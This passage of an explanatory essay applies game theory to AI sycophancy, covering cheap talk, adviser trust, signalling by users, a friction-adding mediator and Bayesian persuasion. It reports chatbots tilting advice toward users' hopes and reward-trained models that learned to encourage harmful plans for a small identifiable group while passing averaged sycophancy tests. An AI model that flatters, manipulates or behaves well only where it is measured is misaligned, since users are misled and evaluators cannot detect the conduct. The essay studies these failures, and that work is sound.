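A fixed bias describes a salesperson on commission better than it describes a sycophantic system. With a fixed b, the system pushes every user to invest more, even one looking for reasons to drop her plan. Conlon and Schwardmann found instead that their chatbot disproportionately offered considerations that supported the way a participant already leaned. *AI Pandering*, a study of political conversations, found the strongest tilt towards simulated users with extreme views. Users who lean in opposite directions therefore face biases of opposite sign, which a single b cannot represent.

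A small change to the model allows for this. Let h be the share the user hopes is right, and suppose the system does best when she invests (1 − w)x + wh, a compromise that puts weight w on her hope and the rest on the truth. The bias is now w(h − x). It pushes her up when the truth falls short of her hope and down when the truth exceeds it. The reasoning about cut-points carries over and gives

length of each range = length of the range below it + 4w(h − t)

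where t is the cut-point between the two. For w = 0.2, the most informative equilibrium depends heavily on what she hopes:

| Share she hopes is right | Cut-points | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083, 0.5 and 0.917 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.049 |

A user who hopes to invest everything can learn only whether the right share lies in the bottom sixth of the scale, because the system pulls her estimate upwards in almost every state, much as it would with a fixed bias. When w is 0.25 or more, she learns nothing. If she hopes to invest half, the system pulls her estimate up when the right share is below half and down when it is above. The system therefore never gains by reporting the wrong half of the scale, and she can learn which half the right share is in as long as w is below 1.

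The calculation assumes that the system knows h. In practice it has to infer her hopes from what she writes, and a user who understands this may choose her words accordingly.

### When only her belief matters

At w = 1, the system's payoff no longer depends on the truth. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders of this kind, whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does. Its examples are salespeople who want to sell the product with the higher commission, politicians who want to win and lawyers who want a favourable ruling.

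In equilibrium, every message such a sender uses must give it the same payoff, since otherwise it would send only the one with the highest payoff. If approval always rises with the user's estimate of her plan, two messages that left her with different estimates would bring different amounts of approval, so no message can change her estimate. Lipnowski and Ravid similarly find that when a think tank always wants a lawmaker to pass one particular reform, communication makes neither of them better off.

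A sender can still convey information if it can succeed in more than one way. Suppose a seller wants to sell any one of several products, and the buyer initially finds them equally promising. The seller can truthfully say which is best, because every recommendation is equally likely to lead to a sale and there is no reason to name the wrong product. Similarly, a system rewarded only for making a user think highly of her best draft could tell her which of two drafts is better, but it could not credibly tell her whether either is good.

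Lipnowski and Ravid also analyse a broker who earns a fee on every trade, whether the client buys or sells. The broker can credibly report whether the client should hold more or less than a certain amount, since both answers generate trade. A provider that profits from any activity is in a similar position, as long as opposite answers produce equal amounts.

When a sender values some successes more than others, it has to make its favourite message less informative. In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing, and the think tank advising him values these outcomes at 1, 2 and 0. Only one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be that one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is the good one. If he believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

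In the equilibrium that is best for the think tank, it recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two-thirds of the time and reform 2 the rest. After hearing "reform 2", the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, so he is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing, and he passes it half the time. Recommending reform 2 therefore gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. Recommending reform 1 also gives it 1, because the lawmaker knows that recommendation is true and always acts on it. The think tank is credible because it has weakened its preferred recommendation until it gains no more from it than from the other.

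The lawmaker is no better off after hearing "reform 2" than if he did nothing, so he gains only when he hears "reform 1", the reform the think tank likes less. The think tank's average payoff is 1. It would get 0 if it stayed silent and 5/3 if it could commit to a rule in advance.

### Accuracy and comfort together

Raters reward accurate answers as well as agreeable ones, so a trained system should fall somewhere between full honesty and pure flattery. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), a working paper by Egorov and Sonin, models an AI that knows more than the user about a state of the world that affects her. The AI's payoff depends on both accuracy and her perceived welfare, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe. Perceived welfare resembles Liang and colleagues' foresight value.

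In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who understand the AI's incentive to please them expect its messages to be tilted and correct for the part of the tilt they can predict. They still learn less than they would from an impartial adviser, because the AI makes its messages depend less on the true state of the world. Users who underestimate the incentive mistake the AI's attempts to please them for information. Their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs, which produces polarisation and radicalisation.

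The savings example shows how both results can arise, though it is much simpler than a model of political advice and is not theirs. Take two users with the same prior, one hoping to invest everything and the other nothing, and let w = 0.2. If both are naive, the system can tell each of them exactly what it wants to. The first hears 0.8x + 0.2 and the second hears 0.8x. Averaged over all states, the first comes to believe that the right share is 0.6 and the second that it is 0.4, only because their hopes differ. If both are informed, their beliefs average 0.5 whatever they hope, but each gets just one of two vague messages.

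Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication can improve how people interpret advice while making the communication itself worse. In the savings example, the second effect is larger. The naive user who hopes to invest everything has an average squared error of 0.013, against 0.049 for an informed user with the same hope. The naive user hears a tilted number that still varies with the truth, whereas the informed user's scepticism means the system can tell her only which of two ranges the truth is in. She loses information this way only once the system has adjusted to her scepticism. If the system is adapted to naive users, she can undo the tilt exactly and make no error, so the example does not show that users should be naive.

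In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. If that holds for real systems, the least-informed users, who most need good advice, get the most distorted advice.

Egorov and Sonin find that distortion is milder when a user's preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and matters most when they diverge. This contradicts the usual worry about echo chambers, that the danger is greatest for people who already believe what they want to believe. For example, a supporter of a government who suspects that its economic policy is failing hopes to hear that it works but does not expect to, so comforting advice can change her beliefs a lot. A supporter who already believes in the policy has less room to change her mind in that direction. The savings example shows the same pattern. Both users in the table of hopes expect the right share to be about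 a half, but the one who also hopes for a half loses a quarter as much as the one who hopes for 1.

Egorov and Sonin propose varying a user's stated preferences and her prior beliefs independently, much as in the example of the user who has found a lump. They show that researchers can use this method to measure how much an AI's answers respond to the state, even when they cannot change the state. For example, researchers who cannot change whether a tariff raised prices can still vary what the user says she hopes and believes about it.

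The savings example suggests why such a test could work. A naive user hears (1 − w)x + wh, where the weights on the truth and the stated hope add up to 1. If raising the stated hope by 0.5 raises the answer by 0.1, then w is 0.2 and the weight on the truth is 0.8. This inference depends on the assumption that the two weights add up to 1. A system that follows stated hopes only a little might also ignore the truth for some other reason, such as not knowing it.

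### Language models as senders

Researchers can test directly whether language models behave like the senders in cheap-talk models. *Truthful AI Advisors* reports an experiment in which eight language models took the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model received a prompt containing the state as a number, the bias and the payoff rules, and had to write one short message to the receiver. The researchers used bias levels of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with the same 200 states at each level. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. With later additions, the study covers 39,569 messages.

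The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned which states tended to go with which messages. The researchers then measured how much each message revealed on a scale from 0, where it is unrelated to the state, to 1, where it identifies which twentieth of the range of possible states the state is in. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

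| Bias | Most ranges possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, though they conveyed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. They reported single numbers rather than ranges, typically the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

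Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when the researchers told them how many ranges it has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. Four models without extended reasoning practically never did. The models may have recalled the formula rather than worked out the ranges from the payoffs, since it is standard and probably appears in their training data. When the researchers instead gave an impossibly high number of ranges, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated the true ranges in 9–35% of messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%.

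The models' unprompted behaviour also made strategic sense. The statistical receiver learned to subtract the bias b, so a sender that announced the state plus its bias lost only b². It would have lost more by sending the same receiver equilibrium ranges. At a bias of 0.04, the loss is 0.0016 for the announcement and 0.0148 for the ranges. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that is inclined to be open from one that has found the message with the smaller loss, and the researchers say that it does not show what the models would do when vagueness would reduce their loss.

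Announcing the state plus the bias is also the sender's best strategy against a receiver who believes whatever she hears, because she then chooses the action the sender likes best. The same message can therefore fully inform a user who knows the bias and can subtract it, but mislead one who doesn't. A real user does not see the bias in a prompt. If she thinks it could be either 0 or 0.12, a report of 0.6 could mean that the state is 0.6 or 0.48.

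People also depart from equilibrium in these games. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which human senders revealed more than theory predicts, and receivers gave biased messages sometimes too much weight and sometimes too little. Lorè and colleagues conclude that neither the theory nor the experiments with people settle what to expect from language models.

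A penalty for lying may explain the extra openness, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds one to the theory. Training that penalises false statements could play the same role in a language model. Suppose the sender also loses k(m − x)² for naming the number m when the state is x, and the receiver subtracts the usual exaggeration. The sender then gains nothing by departing from x + b/k, as long as there is room on the scale above it. With k = 1, this is the state plus the bias, which is the message the language models sent. Full disclosure with a constant exaggeration can therefore be stable when lying is penalised, although the match does not show that the language models face such a penalty.

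Equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast of what a language model will tell a user today, since it predicts vague messages and the models sent precise but inflated ones. It may better predict how models will behave after repeated retraining on users' ratings. *Truthful AI Advisors* cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024) in which learning algorithms trained by playing the game tended to convey less as the bias increased. Until models have adjusted in that way, a better forecast is that their answers will be quite informative but slanted, and that the user's beliefs will depend on how well she corrects for the slant.

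### Advice from a system that might be misaligned

To correct for an adviser's bias, a user needs some idea of its size and direction. In *Robust Trust* (2026), Dworczak and Smolin ask how a user should treat advice when she knows only the probability that the adviser is honest. A dishonest adviser may send any message. The user looks for the rule for responding to advice that gives her the highest average payoff in the worst case, where a dishonest adviser tries to harm her as much as possible.

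The best rule has a set of reports, called a trust region, that she takes at face value. When a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the adviser had given the nearest report on its boundary, using a measure of distance derived from her own payoffs. When only two states are possible, the region is an interval around her prior.

Suppose the user wants to know whether her business plan will succeed, and initially thinks the chance is 50%. An honest adviser would put the probability at 10%, 40%, 60% or 90%, each equally often. The user's loss is the squared difference between the probability she acts on and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The adviser has an 80% chance of being honest. The most harmful dishonest adviser says "90%" whenever its evidence points to failure and "10%" whenever it points to success.

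When she hears "60%", she can take it at face value, because a dishonest adviser would have chosen something more extreme. "90%" is harder to interpret. An honest adviser says it in 20% of all cases, and a dishonest one says it in 10%, when the true probability averages 25%. Her belief should therefore be (0.2 × 90% + 0.1 × 25%)/0.3, or about 68%. The trust region runs from 32% to 68%, and its width depends on how likely the adviser is to be honest:

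| Chance that the adviser is honest | She treats "60%" as | She treats "90%" as |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 50% or less | 50% | 50% |

If the adviser is less than 50% likely to be honest, she does best to ignore the advice. Dworczak and Smolin prove that this threshold holds generally when there are two states. With more states, the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of states. If she can only say yes or no to the plan and has no information of her own, the best rule is almost always to trust the adviser completely or not at all.

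The rule protects her against any form of dishonesty, so she does not need to know whether the system flatters her, frightens her or pushes a product. But sycophancy is more predictable than the worst case, and a user who knows that the system's fault is flattery can fully trust bad news, which the rule discounts. Suppose she hopes the plan will succeed and knows that a dishonest system would always say "90%". If there is an 80% chance that the system is honest, she should treat "90%" as 70%, much as before. But only an honest system would say "10%", so she should believe it fully, whereas under the robust rule she would treat it as 32%.

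She also needs to know the probability that the adviser is honest, which for a chatbot may change from one question to the next. A bias present in every answer does not fit the model well either, because Dworczak and Smolin's adviser is either entirely truthful or free to say anything.

In this model, the user may have information of her own, which she combines with the adviser's report. She never gains by telling the adviser what she knows, because a dishonest adviser could use it to choose a more damaging message. Chatbot users, however, routinely explain what they think and what they are hoping for before they ask their question.

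## Signalling: what users reveal about what they want

What a user writes before her question can show the system which answer she hopes for and whether she is willing to be corrected. Two people might each tell a chatbot that a neighbour is watching them. One is unsure and wants help weighing the evidence, while the other has made up her mind and wants agreement. In a signalling model, the user is the sender, her type is what she wants from the conversation, and the system responds to what she reveals.

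Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how actions can reveal a person's type when their statements about it can't be trusted. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant would claim to be productive. In his main example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and a unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 1/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1 and costs a more productive worker 0.75 but a less productive one 1.5, so only the more productive workers get the education. Employers are then right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even if it taught the workers nothing useful.

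A chatbot could use the same device. Suppose it gives candid treatment to any user who first reads a page of objections to her own view. Candid treatment is worth B to her. Reading the page costs an enquiring user c₁ and an approval-seeking user c₂. Only the enquiring user will read it if

c₁ < B < c₂

If B is 5, c₁ is 2 and c₂ is 8, the enquirer gains 3 by reading, and the approval-seeker would lose 3. If c₁ and c₂ were both 2, both users would read, and if they were both 8, neither would. Either way, the system would learn nothing about a user's type. Signalling also uses up resources, since the enquirer gives up 2 for treatment she could have had for nothing if the system had known her type.

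### A mediator that adds friction

*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) applies this idea to delusional spirals. Its growth-seekers and validation-seekers correspond to the enquirers and approval-seekers above. In the model, both types state the same opinion, and stating it does not itself lower their payoff. A sycophantic system then sends both types whatever evidence is most likely to make them keep that opinion. The paper describes this as a pooling equilibrium.

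Their remedy, the Epistemic Mediator, monitors the user's beliefs and adds friction when her confidence rises while her uncertainty falls sharply. Friction of strength F lowers an enquirer's utility by 0.2F and an approval-seeker's by 0.8F. If the interaction is worth v to each of them, the enquirer accepts friction when F is below 5v, and the approval-seeker resists it when F is above 1.25v. Friction between 1.25v and 5v should therefore separate the two types, by the same condition as in the objections example.

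The mediator also saves a copy of the user's belief when it is fairly uncertain and steady. If her responses to friction suggest that she is an approval-seeker, the mediator restores the latest copy.

Beaumaster and Schrater tested the mediator in an adapted version of Chandra and colleagues' simulation. They ran 1,000 conversations of 50 turns for each condition, with a 90% chance that the system was sycophantic on each turn. A conversation counted as a spiral if the user became more than 90% sure of her suspicion. This happened in 53.6% of conversations without the mediator, 16.6% with friction alone and 9.0% with friction and rollback.

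When the simulation included both types, 0.8% of enquirers and 38.7% of approval-seekers spiralled, a 48-fold difference. Both groups had the mediator, so this difference does not measure how much the mediator helps. In the main simulation, friction and rollback together made spirals about six times rarer.

### Why an approval-seeker would hide her type

Beaumaster and Schrater's proof of pooling assumes that the system's payoff depends on the opinion the user states and not on her type. Two users who state the same opinion therefore get the same answer, but this doesn't show that they would choose the same words. If the system ignores what users say about their motives, users lose nothing by being honest about them. Honest statements that the system ignores are therefore also an equilibrium, although Beaumaster and Schrater claim that pooling is the only one.

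In Spence's model, less productive workers want to imitate more productive ones because both value higher pay. An approval-seeker who doesn't want candid treatment has no similar reason to imitate an enquirer. Suppose candid treatment is worth B₁ to the enquirer and B₂ to the approval-seeker, and signalling for it costs them c₁ and c₂. Separation requires B₁ > c₁ and B₂ < c₂. If B₁ is positive and B₂ is negative, both conditions hold even when the signal costs nothing, so a plain question is enough. The enquirer can ask what is wrong with her theory, and the approval-seeker can ask to be told she is right. *SyPS* (2026), a test of how wording affects sycophancy, includes a prompt in which the user says she really needs to hear that her view is reasonable.

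A system rewarded for approval would also benefit from acting on what users say they want. Suppose agreement wins approval from 90% of approval-seekers and 40% of enquirers, while candour wins it from 20% of approval-seekers and 80% of enquirers. With equal numbers of each type, agreeing with everyone wins approval 65% of the time, being candid with everyone wins it 50% of the time, and giving each type what it wants wins it 85% of the time. Both types of user and the system prefer this last outcome, so users have no reason to misstate what they want, and the system can rely on what they say even though lying carries no penalty. But this doesn't protect approval-seekers from a spiral, because they now get agreement more reliably.

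Some approval-seekers might still ask for candour, because they value praise more when it seems sincere. Suppose an approval-seeker values sincere praise at 10, praise she has requested at 2, and criticism at −10. If she thinks a candid answer will be favourable with probability p, she will ask for one when 10p − 10(1 − p) > 2, that is, when p is above 60%. Her request then sounds just like an enquirer's, but this does little harm if the system is candid with both.

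The mediator gives approval-seekers a stronger reason to hide their type, because once it identifies one, it undoes the confidence she came for. Beaumaster and Schrater argue that hiding would be worse for her, because she would have to accept friction on every turn, while revealing her type leads to a single rollback. They assume the rollback is no worse for her than one bout of friction, which seems to be an underestimate for someone who wants to keep her belief. Their calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that she would switch to a chatbot without a mediator.

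The paper calls the spiral a "coordination trap" and compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but these are different games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on the other's, and they can get stuck in the worse of two equilibria. The paper's model fits neither game, because the sycophantic system achieves its goal when the user keeps her opinion, so a spiral does not leave both players worse off. Also, before the mediator steps in, the user only applies Bayes' rule and has no strategy to choose.

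A coordination trap could arise in a different model, in which users weigh objections only if they expect candour and developers train for candour only if users reward it. A credible announcement by the developer might then be enough to move both sides to the better equilibrium. An announcement would not be enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side would still gain by defecting. Someone would have to change the payoffs.

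### How much the simulation assumes

The simulated users do not decide whether to accept friction. Beaumaster and Schrater program the response of each type. When the mediator intervenes, it replaces an enquirer's belief with a mixture of 70% her own belief and 30% complete uncertainty, so a belief of 90% falls to 78%. An approval-seeker undoes 60% of the change, so hers falls only to about 85%. The two types differ in no other way, and the gap in their spiral rates depends heavily on how much friction the approval-seeker undoes:

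| Share of friction she undoes | Approval-seekers who spiral | Enquirers who spiral | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 4.0 |
| 60% | 38.7% | 0.8% | 48 |
| 70% | 51.2% | 0.6% | 85 |
| 90% | 74.1% | 0.2% | over 300 |

The jump from 4 to 48 comes mostly from the enquirers, whose rate drops from 5.8% to 0.8%. This is odd because the rule for updating their beliefs does not depend on the share of friction undone. The paper does not explain the drop. The direction of the difference between the types follows from the assumptions, and the figure of 48 is weak evidence about real users.

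The mediator was also poor at telling the types apart. In theory, it should become almost certain of a user's type as friction events accumulate, but in the simulation it classified only 55.5% of users correctly, against 50% by chance. Beaumaster and Schrater suggest this is partly because friction itself pulls every user's belief towards 50%, which makes approval-seekers look compliant.

In the simulation, rollback resets the user's belief directly, which no chatbot can do. A real mediator could restore its own record of the user's earlier belief and change what the chatbot says next, but the user would still remember the conversation.

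To check that the mediator does not prevent learning altogether, the paper requires the average final belief to be below 45% or above 55%. This is a weak test, because the average can be near 50% even when beliefs have moved a long way in opposite directions. Without the mediator, the average final belief was 54%, even though more than half of the users ended above 90%, so the others must have averaged 12% or less.

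Beaumaster and Schrater then replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, instructed to be highly sycophantic, and kept the simulated user. About 40% of GPT-4o's replies neither confirmed nor contradicted the user's suspicion. When these replies were counted as confirmation, all conversations spiralled without the mediator, 47% with friction alone, and 16.5% with both friction and rollback. When they were counted as contradiction, the figures were 55.8%, 0% and 37%, so adding rollback to friction increased spirals. Without the instruction to be sycophantic, GPT-4o produced almost no spirals.

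### Systems that tell users apart

Training on approval can teach a system to treat users differently. In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, most users rewarded responsible advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful plans. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

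This follows from the formula for reward training, which applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a model starts out agreeing half the time and β is 0.25. For 2% of users, agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction, and for the rest it earns 0.5 less. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two groups, the trained model agrees with both about 13% of the time. If a cue identifies them, it agrees with the minority 88% of the time and with the majority 12% of the time. The overall rate is still about 13%, so a test that averages over users would miss the change. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2% of users rewarding harmful advice, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

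The simulated users' backgrounds were written to differ between the groups, so the experiment shows what training can produce when cues exist, not how often real users provide them. Later studies tested widely used models with richer information about users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people. Memory profiles of users were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately.

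Some of the extra agreement does not depend on recognising the user. Jain and Park found that some models became more sycophantic even when the added context was synthetic and did not come from the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise found that an earlier personal conversation increased inappropriate agreement even when it belonged to someone else, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Personal talk may make a system more agreeable whoever is talking. Clearer evidence against pooling comes from the same study's earlier finding that models agreed inappropriately more than twice as often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Those users' wording was enough to produce the difference without any costly signal.

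Systems can also misread what users want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person behind a message. For questions about personal conduct and relationships, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. For trivia questions, the models more often described someone testing knowledge. They then found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to these assumptions. Adjusting the patterns changed how sycophantic the answers were, which suggests that the assumptions influence the answers.

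In a separate user study, the same researchers found that people expect objective information more often when they ask an AI a question than when they ask a person the same question. A system that has learned from conversations between people may therefore mistake enquirers for approval-seekers. It would then reassure both types, as in Beaumaster and Schrater's model, but for a different reason. Adding friction would be a burdensome way to correct this if the system could instead ask the user what she wants. It is less clear that the system would act properly on her answer. When the researchers strengthened the internal pattern for "the user is seeking objectivity", sycophancy increased, contrary to their expectation.

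### When to withhold an opinion

If a system can use what it learns about a user to please her, she may be better off telling it less. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a related choice in medicine. A designer decides which patient attributes to show an AI that may be aligned or misaligned, and then treats the patients whom the AI's report identifies as likely to benefit. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0.

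In their opening example, 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have and 60% lack. At best, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. A misaligned AI has to report figures that fit the known total of 40%, but it can still falsely claim that two-thirds of the 60% without the attribute need treatment and that nobody in the other group does. The designer then treats everyone without the attribute, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6. Showing the AI nothing and treating nobody gives a payoff of 0. Of these two options, showing the attribute is better only if the designer puts more than 60% weight on the best case.

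The designer can also limit the damage by revealing less. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1% of them, it can cause at most that 1% to receive treatment wrongly. Fudenberg and Liang show that it is best to disclose attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and leave the rest pooled. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, they should first withhold information about groups whose need is very low or very high, because the default decision for those groups is already fairly safe. Information about groups whose need is close to 50% should be withheld last.

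An aligned AI needs a patient's attributes in order to help, but a user's opinion adds little if she has already given the system the facts behind it. The opinion also shows a sycophantic system which way to tilt its answer. In the savings example from the cheap-talk model, a user hopes that investing everything is right, and the system puts a weight of 0.2 on her hope. If she doesn't reveal it and users' hopes average out at investing half, the system does best to tilt its answer towards half instead. Her average squared error then falls from 0.013 to 0.003 if she is naive. If she is informed, her loss in the most informative equilibrium falls from 0.049 to 0.012. A user who does hope that investing half is right gains nothing by staying silent.

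Withholding an opinion deprives the adviser of useful information when the opinion is evidence. A parent may be sure that a child is ill without being able to say why, and a good adviser should give that some weight. The parent can keep most of the benefit of withholding by asking first and giving her opinion afterwards. If the answer then changes by more than her opinion warrants as evidence, the excess is a rough measure of the tilt.

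An enquirer has reason to say that she wants objections, because this tells the system how to treat her. But she also has reason to hide her hope that the plan is sound, since revealing it would tell the system which conclusion will please her.

Hiding an opinion from the system can be hard. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, the system inferred users' political opinions from the way they phrased their questions, and a memory profile can carry an opinion over from an earlier conversation. Telling the system to disregard information works less well than withholding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with disputes in which one party was the user. Instructions to ignore that fact had little effect on a small Qwen model and reduced GPT-4.1's bias only slightly. When told simply not to be sycophantic,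 GPT-4.1 began to favour the other party. A user who describes the dispute as one between two strangers avoids both problems, provided her account doesn't reveal which one she is.

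## Bayesian persuasion: misleading with chosen evidence

Keeping her hopes to herself protects a user from a system that tilts its answers towards them, but not from one that has its own goal and chooses which evidence she sees. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* how far such a sender can sway a receiver who knows exactly what it is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must then report whatever he finds. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows both his goal and which investigation he chose.

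Their numbers apply to a user with a business plan. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the plan is sound. If she leaves the conversation thinking the chance is at least 50%, she will go ahead with the plan and give the system a thumbs-up. The system gets a higher payoff from a thumbs-up whether or not the plan is sound. Before it looks at the plan, it commits to a test, tells her how the test works, and promises to report the result truthfully. A pass counts as an endorsement.

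A test that reveals nothing leaves her at 30%, and she never approves. A perfect test wins her approval 30% of the time. The best test for the system passes every sound plan and 3/7 of the unsound ones:

| Plan | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Unsound | 30% | 40% | 70% |

Half of the plans that pass are sound, so when a plan passes, she gives it a 50% chance of being sound. This leaves her indifferent, and the model assumes that she then approves. She approves 60% of her plans, twice the share that are sound, even though she knows the rule and why the system chose it.

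The test doesn't make her decisions any more accurate. She makes the right decision 70% of the time, going ahead with the 30% of plans that are sound and dropping the 40% that fail the test. She would also have been right 70% of the time if she had dropped every plan without asking.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this rule hold much more generally. First, when the user takes the system's least-preferred action, she is certain that it is the right one. In this example, a fail proves that the plan is unsound, because failing a sound plan would lose the system approval and gain it nothing. Second, when she takes the action the system prefers, she is only just convinced that it is right. If she were more convinced than necessary, the system could get more endorsements by passing more unsound plans.

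She would therefore gain from a stricter standard, provided the system knew about it and believed she would keep to it. If she insisted on a 75% chance that the plan was sound, the test that best served the system would pass only 1/7 of unsound plans. She would then go ahead 40% of the time and make the right decision 90% of the time.

### The average belief cannot move

The user's belief after the test, averaged over the possible results, must equal her belief before it. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. If she expected the test to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only limit Bayes' rule imposes, so any spread of beliefs with the right average can be produced by some test.

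Finding the best test therefore means finding the best spread of beliefs. Write p for her prior, v(μ) for the system's payoff when she ends up with belief μ, and q₁, q₂ and so on for the chances of her ending up at μ₁, μ₂ and so on. The most the system can get on average is

V(p) = the largest possible q₁v(μ₁) + q₂v(μ₂) + …, given that q₁μ₁ + q₂μ₂ + … = p

The solution is easiest to see on a graph of the system's payoff against her belief. A string pulled tight over the top of the graph would touch the peaks and run straight across the dips. This string traces the concave envelope, and its height at her prior is V(p). For the business plan, the payoff is 0 below a belief of 50% and 1 from there on, so the string rises from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at 50% and then runs flat. At her prior of 30%, its height is 0.6. The two ends of the rising stretch, 0% and 50%, are the beliefs that the best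 test produces, and Bayes' rule gives the pass probabilities needed to produce them. An unsound plan passes with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.7, or 3/7.

How much the system should reveal to maximise approval depends on how the user gives it. If she gives a thumbs-up only when her belief reaches a threshold, the graph jumps at that point, and the system does best with a partly informative test that can bring her belief exactly to the threshold. If she instead gave a rating in proportion to her belief, the graph would be a straight line and no test could raise the average rating. If her rating rose steeply at first and then levelled off, the system would do best to reveal nothing. If it rose slowly at first and then steeply, the system would do best to reveal everything.

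### A fixed rule that the user cannot see

All of this assumes that the system commits to its rule and that the user knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by citing cases where institutions enforce it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica (2019) adds in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that the model still applies when a school already knows its students' abilities as it sets its grading policy, as long as there are many students and the policy is public.

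*The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that Bayesian persuasion also fits the text of chatbots trained on human feedback, and does so better than cheap talk, because training shapes a chatbot's policy according to how its output affects readers. This is right about one half of the assumption, since developers fix a model's weights before the conversation starts and the model cannot see a bad plan and then abandon its rule. Later changes to the model do not affect the current answer.

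The other half of the assumption fails because the user cannot see the rule. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) distinguishes a rule that the receiver cannot observe from one that does not fully bind the sender, and both from the designer's uncertainty. Developers face that uncertainty too. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update without a sycophancy evaluation, so it could not have told users how often the model endorsed bad ideas. Even a published average rate might mislead a particular user, since training can produce a model that behaves well with most people and badly with a small, identifiable group.

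Once the user has to guess the rule, the outcome depends on her guess. Suppose the system still endorses every sound plan and 3/7 of unsound ones:

| Share of unsound plans she thinks it endorses | Her belief after an endorsement | How often she approves | Her average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 1/7 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 3/7 (correct) | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Any share from none to all, equally likely | 46% | 0% | 28% |

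The user's average belief can now shift in the direction of her mistake, so hiding the rule helps the system only with users who trust it too much. If a user thinks the system never endorses an unsound plan, the system could do even better by endorsing every plan, because she would approve them all. The user in the last row is merely unsure about the rule, but an endorsement leaves her just short of 50%, so the system loses all its approvals.

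If the system could also change its rule in response to her guess, the game would become cheap talk from a sender whose payoff depends only on approval. A user who realised this would ignore its endorsements and stay at 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never gains more without commitment than with it, so 60% is the maximum for any user who interprets the messages correctly.

Training is another reason to doubt that Bayesian persuasion fits AI systems. It selects a rule by how raters react, and raters do not know the rule either. If they take endorsements at face value, training will push the system towards endorsing everything, rather than towards the 3/7 rate that works best on someone who knows the rule.

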